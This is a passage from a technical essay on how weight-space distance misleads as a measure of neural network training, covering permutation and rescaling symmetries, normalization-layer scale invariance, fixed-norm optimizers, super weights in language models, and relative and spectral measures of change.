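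Other results suggest that real differences remain after reordering. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between reordered convolutional networks, and suggests that SGD with a large learning rate explores "a genuinely diverse set of solutions". *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from a teacher network, and finds that the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again as width grows (double descent).

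Ainsworth and colleagues concede that nobody can realistically disprove the conjecture for a wide network, because a failed search may have missed the right ordering. They also constructed solutions that no reordering connects, though SGD did not produce them. The evidence supports the claim that reordering accounts for much of the apparent distance between independent runs, but not that all runs find the same function.

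### Why a single run stays near one copy

These copies matter much less if training never moves between them. For rescaling, we can prove that it doesn't, at least under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

Consider one ReLU neuron with a list of incoming weights w and a list of outgoing weights a. Let g_w and g_a be the gradients of the loss with respect to these weights. Changing (w, a) to (cw, a/c) leaves the loss constant, so its rate of change with c must be zero. At c = 1 this gives

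w·g_w − a·g_a = 0

Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −g_w and a at the rate −g_a. Therefore

d/dt (‖w‖² − ‖a‖²) = −2(w·g_w − a·g_a) = 0

Under gradient flow, the squared norm of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays at its initial value. For the single neuron, this difference is 0 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), so gradient flow can't move between the two points, whatever the training data. In attention, gradient flow conserves the matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ, by a similar derivation.

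The conservation law also limits which functions a run can reach. From (1, 1), the two weights must stay equal in size, so to reach (1, −1) they would have to pass through (0, 0). The gradient vanishes there, and gradient flow slows so much on the way that it never arrives. A neuron that starts at (1, 0.5) can reverse its sign, because w² − a² = 0.75 keeps w away from zero while a goes from positive to negative. The initial balance between the weights therefore affects what the neuron can learn, and neither Euclidean distance nor path length reflects this.

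Real training takes finite steps, which weaken the law. A step of size η changes ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² by

η²(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_a‖²)

The terms proportional to the step size η cancel, so halving η reduces the change per step to about a quarter. Training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total drift roughly halves. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) gives a looser guarantee for finite steps in a problem where two factors multiply to fit a target. Early in training, the useful part of each factor stays at most 100 times as large as the other's.

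Rescaling leaves the loss on every batch unchanged, so noise from small batches breaks the law only through the same η² term. In the neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, g_w = a·s and g_a = w·s, where s is the rate at which the loss changes with the product aw. Each step multiplies w² − a² by 1 − η²s². Unless the steps are very large, this brings the two weights closer in size, so noise pushes the neuron away from lopsided settings like (100, 0.01).

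Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which also brings a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights closer in size. Suppose the neuron starts at (2, 0.5) and fitting the data keeps the product aw close to 1. Weight decay then moves it towards (1, 1), a distance of 1.12, with almost no change in the function. Some of the distance in a single run can therefore be movement between weights that compute nearly the same function.

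Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the weights no longer move in proportion to the gradients and the derivation fails. In the extreme case where every weight moves at the same speed, w − a stays constant instead of w² − a², as long as both weights are positive. This still rules out a move from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), but neurons with many weights have no equally simple law.

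Permutation has no conservation law of this kind. To swap two neurons, training would have to move each one's weights to the other's position. The available evidence suggests this is uncommon. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a single reordering aligns two training runs at every step. If neurons often swapped during training, a reordering that worked at one step would fail at the next. Ainsworth and colleagues had trouble finding good orderings early in training, but they cite a result from *Random initialisations performing above chance* that the ordering found at the end also connects the two random starting points. The ordering therefore seems to be set at initialization.

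Lipton's five networks shared an initialization, so their neurons began in the same order. If training preserves that order, permutation doesn't explain the distances between the networks, which would weaken Lipton's suggestion that symmetry explains their equal spacing. Kwok and colleagues reordered neurons in networks that also shared an initialization, and this didn't lower the barrier, which also suggests that permutation isn't the explanation.

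### Which comparisons symmetry distorts

Symmetry makes weight-space distance most misleading when two networks have different random initializations. Every ordering of the neurons is equally likely, so the networks will almost certainly be far apart even if they compute the same function. The distance between them is therefore poor evidence that training explored widely.

Rescaling and permutation cause the least trouble along a single run with small steps, because the distance from initialization includes little movement between weights that compute the same function, although weight decay can add some. The same applies to fine-tuning. In *VeFA*, Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) object to using cosine similarity to measure how far fine-tuning has turned a weight matrix, because reordering hidden neurons can change the similarity without changing any output. They are right about the mathematics,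 but fine-tuning starts with the neurons in their pretrained order and is unlikely to rearrange them.

Comparing the distances that two runs travel is still risky, even if neither run moves between copies. Suppose gradient flow doubles the output of the neuron ReLU(x). From (1, 1), the weights move to (1.41, 1.41), a distance of 0.59. From (100, 0.01), they move to about (100, 0.02), a distance of 0.01. The two runs compute the same function at the start and the same function at the end, but the first travels 59 times as far. The tangent kernel also depends on this choice of scale.

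### Measures that remove the symmetries

We could try to remove the symmetries by taking the shortest distance between any copy of one network and any copy of the other. This works in principle for permutation, because reordering two networks in the same way doesn't change the distance between them. It fails for rescaling, because networks that compute different functions can have copies arbitrarily close together. For example, the neurons (1, 1) and (1, −1) compute opposite functions, but for any c > 0 they have copies at (c, 1/c) and (c, −1/c), which are 2/c apart.

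Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by treating all copies of a network as one point in a smaller space, called the quotient space. They measure lengths there by how much the outputs change on a sample of inputs, so the part of a small weight movement that changes the function counts, and the part that only moves between copies does not. The theory covers networks with one hidden layer and excludes those with inactive or duplicate neurons, which a wide trained network may well contain.

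An option that takes less compute is to convert every network to a standard scale before comparing weights. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, first aligns all the networks to one reference network, then divides each ReLU neuron's incoming weights by their norm and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. This turns (100, 0.01) into (1, 1). But the distances depend on the standard chosen. Under this rule, going from ReLU(x) to 4·ReLU(x) moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 4), a distance of 3. A rule that made incoming and outgoing weights equal in size would move them from (1, 1) to (2, 2), a distance of 1.41.

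The path norm doesn't require choosing a scale. To compute it, we multiply the squares of the weights along each route from an input to an output, add up the results and take the square root. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each route through it by c and divides another by c, so the path norm stays the same. But the path norm measures the size of a single network, and it is the same for (1, 1) and (1, −1). To get a distance between two networks, we could compare the products of the weights along each route, keeping their signs. The table applies this to the single neuron, starting from (1, 1).

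| New weights (w, a) | New function | Euclidean distance | Distance after scaling incoming weights to norm 1 | Change in the product wa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0.01) | ReLU(x), as before | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −ReLU(x) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | −ReLU(−x) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 |

The last row shows that different functions can have the same product wa. The product is 1 for both ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x), but the first function is zero for negative inputs and the second is zero for positive ones. A distance built from these products would also need to account for which inputs activate each neuron.

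The unadjusted norm of the weights can still be useful if training controls their scale. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired four measures of sharpness with four measures of a network's size and tested how well each pair explained the gap between training and test loss. The norm of the weights worked well in some settings, such as SGD with weight decay, even though rescaling can change it arbitrarily. This makes sense if weight decay has already moved the networks towards balanced copies. A measure based on the network's outputs was more robust than any measure based on weights.

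Networks have other symmetries besides rescaling and reordering. A neuron with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights without changing the function, and two neurons with identical incoming weights can divide their outgoing weights in any way that preserves the sum. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these and several others, and gives an exact test of whether the symmetries in its catalogue connect two networks. For ReLU networks, the test groups neurons that switch on or off at the same boundary. It multiplies each neuron's outgoing weights by the norm of its incoming weights, adds up the results within each group, and compares the totals along with a leftover linear part. This correctly separates (1, 1) from (−1, −1). The test applies only to networks with one hidden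 layer, and it gives a yes or no instead of a distance.

Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best ordering, or exact weight matching, is NP-hard in networks with more than two layers of weights, so researchers don't expect a fast method that always works. Their approximate method improves the ordering one layer at a time and finishes in seconds to minutes, but the distance it finds can be larger than the true minimum.

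Aligning many networks at once is harder than aligning two. *Simultaneous linear connectivity* argues that the evidence supports alignment only between pairs, and that an ordering that aligns a network with one other network may not align it with a third. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out a flaw in the version of Git Re-Basin for several networks, which aligns each network with the average of the others even though that average may have a high loss. Merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, avoids this but takes more computation.

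In transformers, reordering accounts for only some of the weight changes that preserve the function, because a permutation is one kind of invertible matrix M. For a single attention head without position-dependent rotations, the product W_Qᵀ W_K does not depend on M, so we can compare two networks' products instead of their separate query and key matrices. To compare two independently trained transformers meaningfully, we would still need to match their heads and neurons first.

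## Normalization layers: weights that grow without changing the function

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons causes limited problems for Euclidean distance within a single run, because gradient flow never moves between rescaled copies of the same network. Normalization layers create another symmetry, and ordinary training moves along it at nearly every step. Most modern networks contain these layers, and the weights before them can move farther from initialization without changing the function.

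### What the layers do

Batch normalization acts on the sum that a neuron computes from its inputs, before the non-linear step. It subtracts the mean of the neuron's sums over the current batch from each sum and divides by their standard deviation. The layer then usually multiplies the result by a trainable gain and adds a trainable bias. If a neuron has the single weight w = 1 and receives the inputs 1, 2 and 3 from a batch of three examples, its sums have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.82, so normalization turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With w = 100, the sums are 100, 200 and 300, and normalization turns them into the same three numbers.

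Layer normalization does the same across the neurons of a layer for one example at a time, so it doesn't need a batch. Many language models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

In all of these, multiplying the weights before the layer by a positive number c has no effect, because the division cancels it:

f(cw) = f(w)

Such weights are scale-invariant, except for a very slight error in practice because the layers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) point out in *Rotational Equilibrium* that batch normalization makes each neuron's weights scale-invariant separately, but layer normalization does so only for a whole layer's weights together. If three neurons produce the sums 1, 2 and 3, doubling all three doesn't change the output of layer normalization, but doubling only the first gives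 2, 2 and 3, which does change it.

### Why each step makes the weights longer

If the function doesn't depend on c, neither does the loss, so L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

w · ∇L(w) = 0

which means that the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w) / c

so weights that are twice as long have a gradient half as large. A plain gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(w), at a right angle to w, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

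‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

Each step adds its own squared length to the squared norm, and without weight decay nothing reduces it again.

Suppose the weights start with norm 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient would always have size 1 if the norm were 1. At norm r the gradient has size 1/r, so each step adds 0.01/r² to r². Over many steps this gives

r⁴ ≈ 1 + 0.02t

After 10,000 steps the norm r is about 3.8. Each step has length 0.1/r, so it turns the weights by an angle of 0.1/r², the length divided by the norm. That angle has fallen from 0.1 radians to about 0.007, even though the learning rate never changed.

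The distance from initialization must now lie between 2.8 and 4.8. It is 2.8 if the weights still point in their original direction, in which case the network computes its original function and has learned nothing, and 4.8 if they point in the opposite direction. So most of the distance comes from the growth in norm.

The weights grow because the training steps have finite size. Under gradient flow, the norm of scale-invariant weights stays constant. In the example, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps lowers the final norm from 3.8 to 3.2. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry measured distance in networks with batch normalization, so some of the distance they found may come from this growth.

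### The same functions at very different distances

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, constructed pairs of training runs that compute the same function at every step but travel very different distances. One run uses weight decay with strength λ and a constant learning rate η:

w_{t+1} = (1 − λη)·w_t − η∇L(w_t)

Write ρ for 1 − λη, which is slightly less than 1, and define a second sequence of weights by v_t = w_t / ρᵗ. Because v_t is a multiple of w_t, both give the same function. Dividing the update by ρ^(t+1) gives

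v_{t+1} = v_t − (η / ρ^(t+1))·∇L(w_t)

Since w_t = ρᵗ·v_t, the gradient at w_t is the gradient at v_t divided by ρᵗ, and therefore

v_{t+1} = v_t − (η / ρ^(2t+1))·∇L(v_t)

This is an ordinary gradient step without weight decay. The second run is unusual only in that its learning rate rises by a factor of 1/ρ² at every step.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, ρ is 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the norm of the second run's weights is 1/ρ^100,000, or about 148, times that of the decayed weights, and the second run's learning rate has risen from 0.1 to about 2,200. If the decayed weights start and end with norm 1, they end at most 2 away from initialization. The second run starts from the same point and ends between about 147 and 149 away.

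Both runs pass through the same functions in the same order. This holds for any sequence of training batches, so if the data were shuffled differently, both procedures would arrive at the same new function. The two therefore search equally widely, however we define breadth, but their distances differ by a factor of more than 70.

Li and Arora tested this by training PreResNet32, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. This changes the growth factor but not the principle. In the first phase of training, they removed weight decay and multiplied the learning rate by 1.481 in every epoch. The norm of the weights grew exponentially, and its square grew in proportion to the learning rate. At that pace, 80 epochs would multiply the learning rate by about 4 × 10¹³ and the norm by nearly 7 million. Over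 a complete schedule, in which the standard run also lowered its learning rate twice, the standard and exponential runs followed similar trajectories and performed similarly.

To make the equivalence hold, Li and Arora froze the last layer, which has no normalization after it, and the gains and biases of the normalization layers. Nobody would choose a learning rate of 2,200 in ordinary work, either. But the weights in the plain example grow without an unusual schedule, and the ordinary choice of whether to use weight decay strongly affects how far a run's weights travel.

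### How weight decay stops the growth

Weight decay shrinks the weights by the fraction ηλ at each step, while the gradient lengthens them. The two effects balance when the loss in squared norm, about 2ηλr², equals the gain, η²g²/r², where g is the size the gradient would have at norm 1. Solving for r gives

r⁴ = ηg² / (2λ)

and the angle turned per step, ηg/r², becomes

angle = √(2ηλ)

The second formula does not include the gradient's size, because larger gradients also lengthen the weights, which exactly cancels the extra turning they would cause. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the weights turn 0.01 radians per step, or about 0.6 degrees. The table continues the earlier example, in which g is 1.

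| Steps | Norm without decay | Angle per step without decay | Norm with decay | Angle per step with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.77 | 0.0071 | 3.05 | 0.0107 |
| 100,000 | 6.69 | 0.0022 | 3.16 | 0.0100 |

Over the 100,000 steps, the weights with decay turn through a total of about 1,060 radians, and the weights without decay through about 440. But the weights with decay end between 2.2 and 4.2 from their starting point, while those without decay end between 5.7 and 7.7 away. Ranking the two runs by distance would therefore give the wrong order for how much their weights changed direction.

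The weights also keep turning after training has reached a good solution. Li and Arora analysed a small classifier that converges to the best possible solution with batch normalization alone or weight decay alone, but never converges with both. If the direction of the weights starts to stabilize, their norm shrinks, which makes each step turn them further until they leave the solution again. Path length and total angle therefore keep rising for as long as such a run continues.

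### Measuring the angle instead

Since the direction of scale-invariant weights determines their effect on the function, an obvious repair is to measure how far the direction has turned. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018), in *Layer rotation*, did this for each layer with the cosine distance from initialization:

cosine distance = 1 − (w · w₀) / (‖w‖·‖w₀‖)

It is 0 if the layer still points in its original direction, 1 if it has turned by a right angle, and 2 if it points the opposite way. Multiplying w by 148 doesn't change this value, so it is the same for Li and Arora's two runs.

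Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also built a tool, Layca, that sets how far each layer rotates per step. It removes the part of the step that points along the weights, scales the rest in proportion to the weights' norm, and then returns the weights to their original norm. They used Layca to train networks on five image-classification tasks, varying the overall speed of rotation and how it was shared among the layers. Every configuration reached about 100 percent training accuracy, and some did so after rotating their layers only slightly. But test accuracy differed by up to 30 percent, and the best results came when nearly all layers had reached a cosine distance of about 1.

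Standard training also fitted the pattern. With SGD alone, the layers stopped turning before they reached 1, and the networks did worse on test images than the best Layca runs, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate. Adding weight decay brought all the layers to 1 and raised the networks' test accuracy to match the best Layca runs. The pattern did not hold at very high learning rates, where layers turned abruptly without lowering the training loss and test accuracy fell.

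These results agree with Chizat and colleagues' finding that a network can fit its training data while its weights barely move and then do badly on new data. They are weaker evidence that a large rotation means a wide search. Layca controls rotation through the size of each step, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of ending far away from the benefit of taking large steps.

Weight decay can also bring the cosine distance close to 1, whether a layer learns something useful or wanders at random. It multiplies the contribution of the initial weights by ρ at each step, so after 100,000 steps in the example that contribution has shrunk to 1/148 of its original size, while the full weight vector has norm 3.16. If the gradient steps had no systematic relation to the initial direction, the cosine of the angle between the initial and current weights would be about 0.002, and the cosine distance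 about 0.998.

Kosson and colleagues measured the speed of turning rather than the total. They call the balance between growth and decay rotational equilibrium, and worked out the angle per step for several optimizers by assuming that the gradients are pure noise. For AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, they obtained

angle = √( 2ηλ·(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) )

norm = √( ηC / (2λ) )

where β₁ is the momentum setting and C is the number of weights in the neuron. With a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.1, β₁ = 0.9 and 768 weights, a neuron turns 0.0032 radians per step and has a norm of 1.96. Halving the learning rate and doubling the decay leaves the angle unchanged but halves the norm, so the neuron turns just as fast while its steps are half as long.

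The predictions held in real training, even though the noise assumption is extreme. Kosson and colleagues measured rotation in ResNet-50 on ImageNet and in a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights. The average rotation converged to the predicted value in all the scale-invariant layers. They also replaced weight decay with a rule that fixes the norm of each neuron's weight vector and rotates the vector by the predicted angle on average. GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 with either method, compared with 3.21 with neither. On a translation task, the replacement did much worse until they adjusted its settings, because the original run had used too little weight decay to reach equilibrium.

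These formulas correctly predict the angular speed in equilibrium from the learning rate, the decay and the momentum alone, so a network trained on noise would turn at the same speed. Angular speed is useful for comparing how fast two optimizers move the weights, but it doesn't measure how widely they searched or what they found.

### Which weights of a transformer are scale-invariant

Angular measures are exact only for scale-invariant weights, and many of a transformer's weights are not scale-invariant. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text, and each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to that vector. In the usual design, each block normalizes its input but not its output. Doubling one block's output matrix therefore doubles its contribution relative to the others, which changes the function.

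If we double the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the words) and every matrix and bias that adds to the stream, the whole stream doubles and the next normalization cancels the change. These parameters are therefore scale-invariant as a group, though not individually, provided the output layer doesn't share its weights with the input embeddings. The output layer is not scale-invariant, because doubling its weights makes the predictions more confident.

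Whether the query and key matrices are scale-invariant depends on the design. Without further normalization, doubling W_Q doubles every attention score. Some recent models normalize the queries and keys before computing the scores, which makes both matrices scale-invariant. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) use such a design for most of the experiments in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, and describe many matrices in modern language models as only approximately scale-invariant. They also note that multiplying a matrix by c and dividing the gain of the preceding normalization layer by c leaves the function unchanged. In that case neither the matrix nor the gain is scale-invariant, and the symmetry is the same kind of rescaling as in a ReLU neuron.

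Kosson and colleagues made their GPT-2 scale-invariant by normalizing its weights directly, which is called weight standardization. They found that the equilibrium rotation was often still close to the scale-invariant prediction without it, so the formulas for rotation speed can be approximately right even when the weights are not exactly scale-invariant. But when the size of the weights affects the function, two sets of weights with a cosine distance of zero can compute different functions.

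### Optimizers that fix the norm

Since 2025, several groups have built optimizers that hold the norm of each weight matrix constant instead of relying on weight decay to control it. Wen and colleagues' version, Hyperball, takes the proposed update u from any existing optimizer and applies

W_new = R · normalize( W − ηR · normalize(u) )

where "normalize" divides a matrix by its Frobenius norm and R is the matrix's norm at initialization. If the update is perpendicular to the weights, the learning rate η is the tangent of the angle turned. Wen and colleagues combined the method with Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the strength of an update across directions, and trained language models with up to 8 billion weights. At 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 percent more training text to reach the same loss, compared with about 10 percent more to match Muon with ordinary weight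 decay.

Fixing the norm makes Euclidean distance easier to interpret. For one matrix that has turned by an angle θ since initialization,

‖W − W₀‖² = 2R²·(1 − cos θ)

so the distance and the cosine distance now carry the same information. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights in Wen and colleagues' setup has R of about 32. Its distance from initialization can't exceed 64, and it will be about 45 once the matrix has turned by a right angle. Growth of the kind in Li and Arora's example can no longer occur in these matrices.

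Path length becomes less informative because each step is about ηR long regardless of the gradient. If η is 0.01 and the updates are roughly perpendicular to the weights, this matrix has a path length of about 3,200 after 10,000 steps, which the researcher could calculate before training starts.

Distance measured over the whole network must still be interpreted with care. Wen and colleagues do not constrain the size of the embeddings and normalization gains, because it can affect the function. A gain can also make changes of scale that its neighbouring matrix, whose norm is fixed, no longer can. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* criticizes fixed-norm methods for giving the matrices no learnable magnitude of their own.

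The choice of norm also matters. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo et al., 2026) fixes the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix can still vary by a factor of up to 32, so distance again mixes changes in the weights' direction with changes in their size.

### Equal angles can have unequal effects

Even with fixed norms, turning the weights by the same angle can change some networks more than others. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on this change for a network with L layers, where each layer's contribution is scaled by 1/√L. Turning every layer by the same small angle can change the output by an amount proportional to √L, so the output of a 64-layer network could change twice as much as that of a 16-layer one. The bound describes the worst case, and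 the effect may be smaller in practice. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Hyperball shifted by a factor of only about 1.4 between 4 and 512 layers.

The effect of rotating a single neuron's weight vector depends on which inputs gain weight. For example, a batch-normalized neuron with two inputs and weights (1, 0) responds only to the first input. If the second input is always zero, like a corner pixel that is black in every image, rotating the weights 45 degrees to (1, 1) changes none of the neuron's outputs.

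Now suppose the two inputs are independent, and the first has a standard deviation of only 0.001 while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Turning the weights by 0.6 degrees, to about (1, 0.01), makes the second input contribute ten times as much variation as the first. Batch normalization scales the sum up to its usual size, and the neuron's output now has a correlation of 0.995 with the second input, which had no effect on it before the turn.

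## Small relative changes that remake a wide network

The direction of a weight change matters even more in a network with millions of weights than in a single neuron, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the output fastest.

### Steps along the gradient and random steps

For a short step δ, the network's output on one input changes by about

g · δ = ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos φ

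where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and φ is the angle between g and the step. A step along the gradient has a cosine of 1. To find the typical cosine of a random step, take a random direction of length 1 in p dimensions and choose the coordinates so that the first one points along the gradient. The squares of the p coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/p. The cosine is the first coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√p.

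A gradient step therefore changes the output about √p times as much as a random step of the same length, or 10,000 times as much in a network with 100 million weights. Suppose a gradient step of length 0.01 changes the output by 1. If the step spreads evenly over the network, each weight moves by one millionth. A random step would need a length of 100 to have the same effect, moving each weight by 0.01. The first-order estimate may well fail before the step reaches that length.

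Euclidean distance counts movement along the gradient and movement in random directions equally. If a run moves 1 along the gradient and 10 in random directions, it ends about 10.05 from initialization. The random movement makes up 99 percent of the squared distance but changes the output only a thousandth as much as the movement along the gradient.

The noise in SGD has an effect somewhere between those of a gradient step and a purely random step. In a network with one output, the gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of the gradient of the output on that example, so noise from random batches pushes the weights in directions that affect the outputs on the training data.

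### Language models that depend on single weights

In some language models, changing one weight out of billions can ruin the network. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, equivalent to guessing evenly among 1,211 words, and its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70 to 35 percent. When they kept this "super weight" and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one point. If those 7,000 weights are about as large as the super weight on average, zeroing them moves the network about 84 times as far in Euclidean distance as zeroing the super weight.

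The super weight sits in an early layer, in the matrix that returns the output of a feed-forward block to the residual stream. It multiplies a signal that is already large, which makes one entry of the residual stream enormous, and later layers pass that entry on unchanged. Without the super weight, the model puts most of its probability on words like "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81 percent probability, while the top prediction without the weight was "the", at 9 percent. When Yu and colleagues restored the enormous entry by hand, average accuracy recovered only to about 50 percent, so the weight must also act in other ways.

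They found at most six such weights in any model they examined. Changing these weights does not always reduce accuracy, and multiplying them by a factor somewhat above 1 slightly improved it.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in every model. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised it from 13 to 47,951. The largest weights in that model are about 0.83, so the Euclidean distance moved was at most about 1.2. Moving each of the model's 1.28 billion weights by 0.0001 would cover about three times that distance.

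Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five other models and concluded that super weights are not universal. But in those models they zeroed the two largest weights instead of looking for the weights behind the largest internal signals, so they may have missed the super weights. Yu and colleagues had already found that zeroing most large weights is harmless. One of the five models, Llama-3.1-8B, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which did collapse when the weights at the published positions were zeroed.

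In a more informative experiment, they trained only 4,096 of OLMo-1B's largest weights on multiple-choice science questions, and accuracy fell from 61 percent to 26 percent, about chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64 percent. The random selection was run only once, but the gap is very large given that both experiments trained the same number of weights with the same learning rate.

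Super weights seem to be less common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested several of these models and found candidate weights in all of them, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when the candidates were set to zero. Its super weights lay inside three experts that other researchers had already identified as critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that open models of this type commonly have a very small number of critical experts.

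In the other models, large internal signals remained after Wesel zeroed the candidate weights, so the signals probably had another source. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports such signals with every feed-forward design it tested, and in a network built only from attention layers. The signals therefore seem to occur in a wider range of networks than their dependence on a single weight does.

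Super weights show that a short move in weight space can drastically change a network's function, but they are weaker evidence about training. Researchers chose these weights to break the model, and gradient descent would not normally make a change that raises the loss so much. To judge how much training can change a network over a short distance, we need to look at the changes that training makes.

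### Change relative to each layer

Zeroing a super weight moves the whole network only a tiny distance in weight space but changes that weight by 100 percent. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring change relative to the size of the weights, one layer at a time.

A network can move only so far before its gradient stops being a reliable guide. A step provably lowers the loss if, in every layer, the gradient changes along the way by a smaller fraction than the cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction. For a step straight downhill, this guarantee holds as long as the gradient changes by less than 100 percent. For a random step that points very slightly downhill, with a cosine of 1/10,000, the change must be less than 0.01 percent.

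To estimate how much the gradient changes, they started with the network f(x) = a·b·x. If a and b both grow by 10 percent, the output grows by 21 percent, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. They proved a similar bound for networks with L layers, with an extra factor that depends on how unevenly the matrices stretch different vectors. They then dropped this factor and assumed that the relative change in the gradient is at most

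(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖_F / ‖W₁‖_F) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖_F / ‖W_L‖_F) − 1

where W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices, ΔW₁ to ΔW_L are their changes and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. They call this measure deep relative trust. If every matrix changes by 10 percent, it gives 21 percent for two layers and 359 percent for sixteen.

Bernstein and colleagues tested this on 2-layer and 16-layer networks trained on MNIST. At ten points during training, they moved every matrix along its gradient by the same fraction of its norm. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially with that fraction. The growth was much milder in the 2-layer network, as the formula predicts.

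The measure also corrects one of the distortions that rescaling causes. To double the output of ReLU(x), a run that starts at (1, 1) moves a much greater Euclidean distance than one that starts at (100, 0.01). The first run multiplies both weights by 1.41, and the second doubles the smaller one. The formula gives 100 percent for both, which is the actual change in the output. But it still counts moves between copies of the same function, so going from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) registers as a change of 19,800 percent even though the output stays the same.

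### Updates act in a few directions

In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) found a mistake in the relative measure Bernstein had helped propose in 2020. Dropping the extra factor is safe only if the weight matrices and their updates each stretch all vectors by roughly the same amount. Random initial matrices come fairly close to this, but gradient updates do not.

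Suppose a layer receives the vector h from one training example. Let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on that example. The gradient step changes the weight matrix by

ΔW = −η · b hᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of the vector b. It sends every vector perpendicular to h to zero and stretches h by the full spectral norm. Therefore, no update with the same spectral norm could have a larger effect on the example that produced it.

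A batch of examples gives an average of many such matrices, which could in principle act in many directions. To measure this, Yang and colleagues used the stable rank:

stable rank = ‖A‖_F² / ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm. The stable rank is 1 for a rank-one matrix and n for an n by n matrix that stretches every vector equally. In networks with hidden layers of 300 neurons, they computed single gradient steps on batches of CIFAR-10 images. The stable rank stayed below 10 even for large batches, out of a possible 300, and the updates remained well aligned with the vectors entering the layer.

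The effect is easiest to calculate for a hidden matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights that starts out orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. Its spectral norm is 1, its Frobenius norm is √4,096 = 64, and a typical weight is 1/64, or about 0.016. The layer's input is a vector h whose 4,096 entries are about 1 each, so h has length 64. The output therefore also has length 64, and its entries, the layer's features, are about 1 each.

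A rank-one update of spectral norm 1 that lines up with h adds a vector of length 64 to the output, so each feature changes by about 1, which is roughly its original size. A rank-one matrix has equal spectral and Frobenius norms, so the update's Frobenius norm is also 1, only 1.6 percent of the initial Frobenius norm of 64.

In lazy training, the spectral norm of the update shrinks with the width n as 1/√n, so it is 1/64 here. The features then change by about 1.6 percent, and the weights change by about 0.02 percent in relative Frobenius norm. The table also includes a random update with the same Frobenius norm as the large rank-one update.

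| Change to the matrix | Relative spectral change | Relative Frobenius change | Change in a typical weight | Change in a typical feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one update, aligned with h | 100% | 1.6% | 0.00024 | 1 |
| Lazy rank-one update, aligned with h | 1.6% | 0.02% | 0.000004 | 0.016 |
| Random update | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.00024 | 0.016 |
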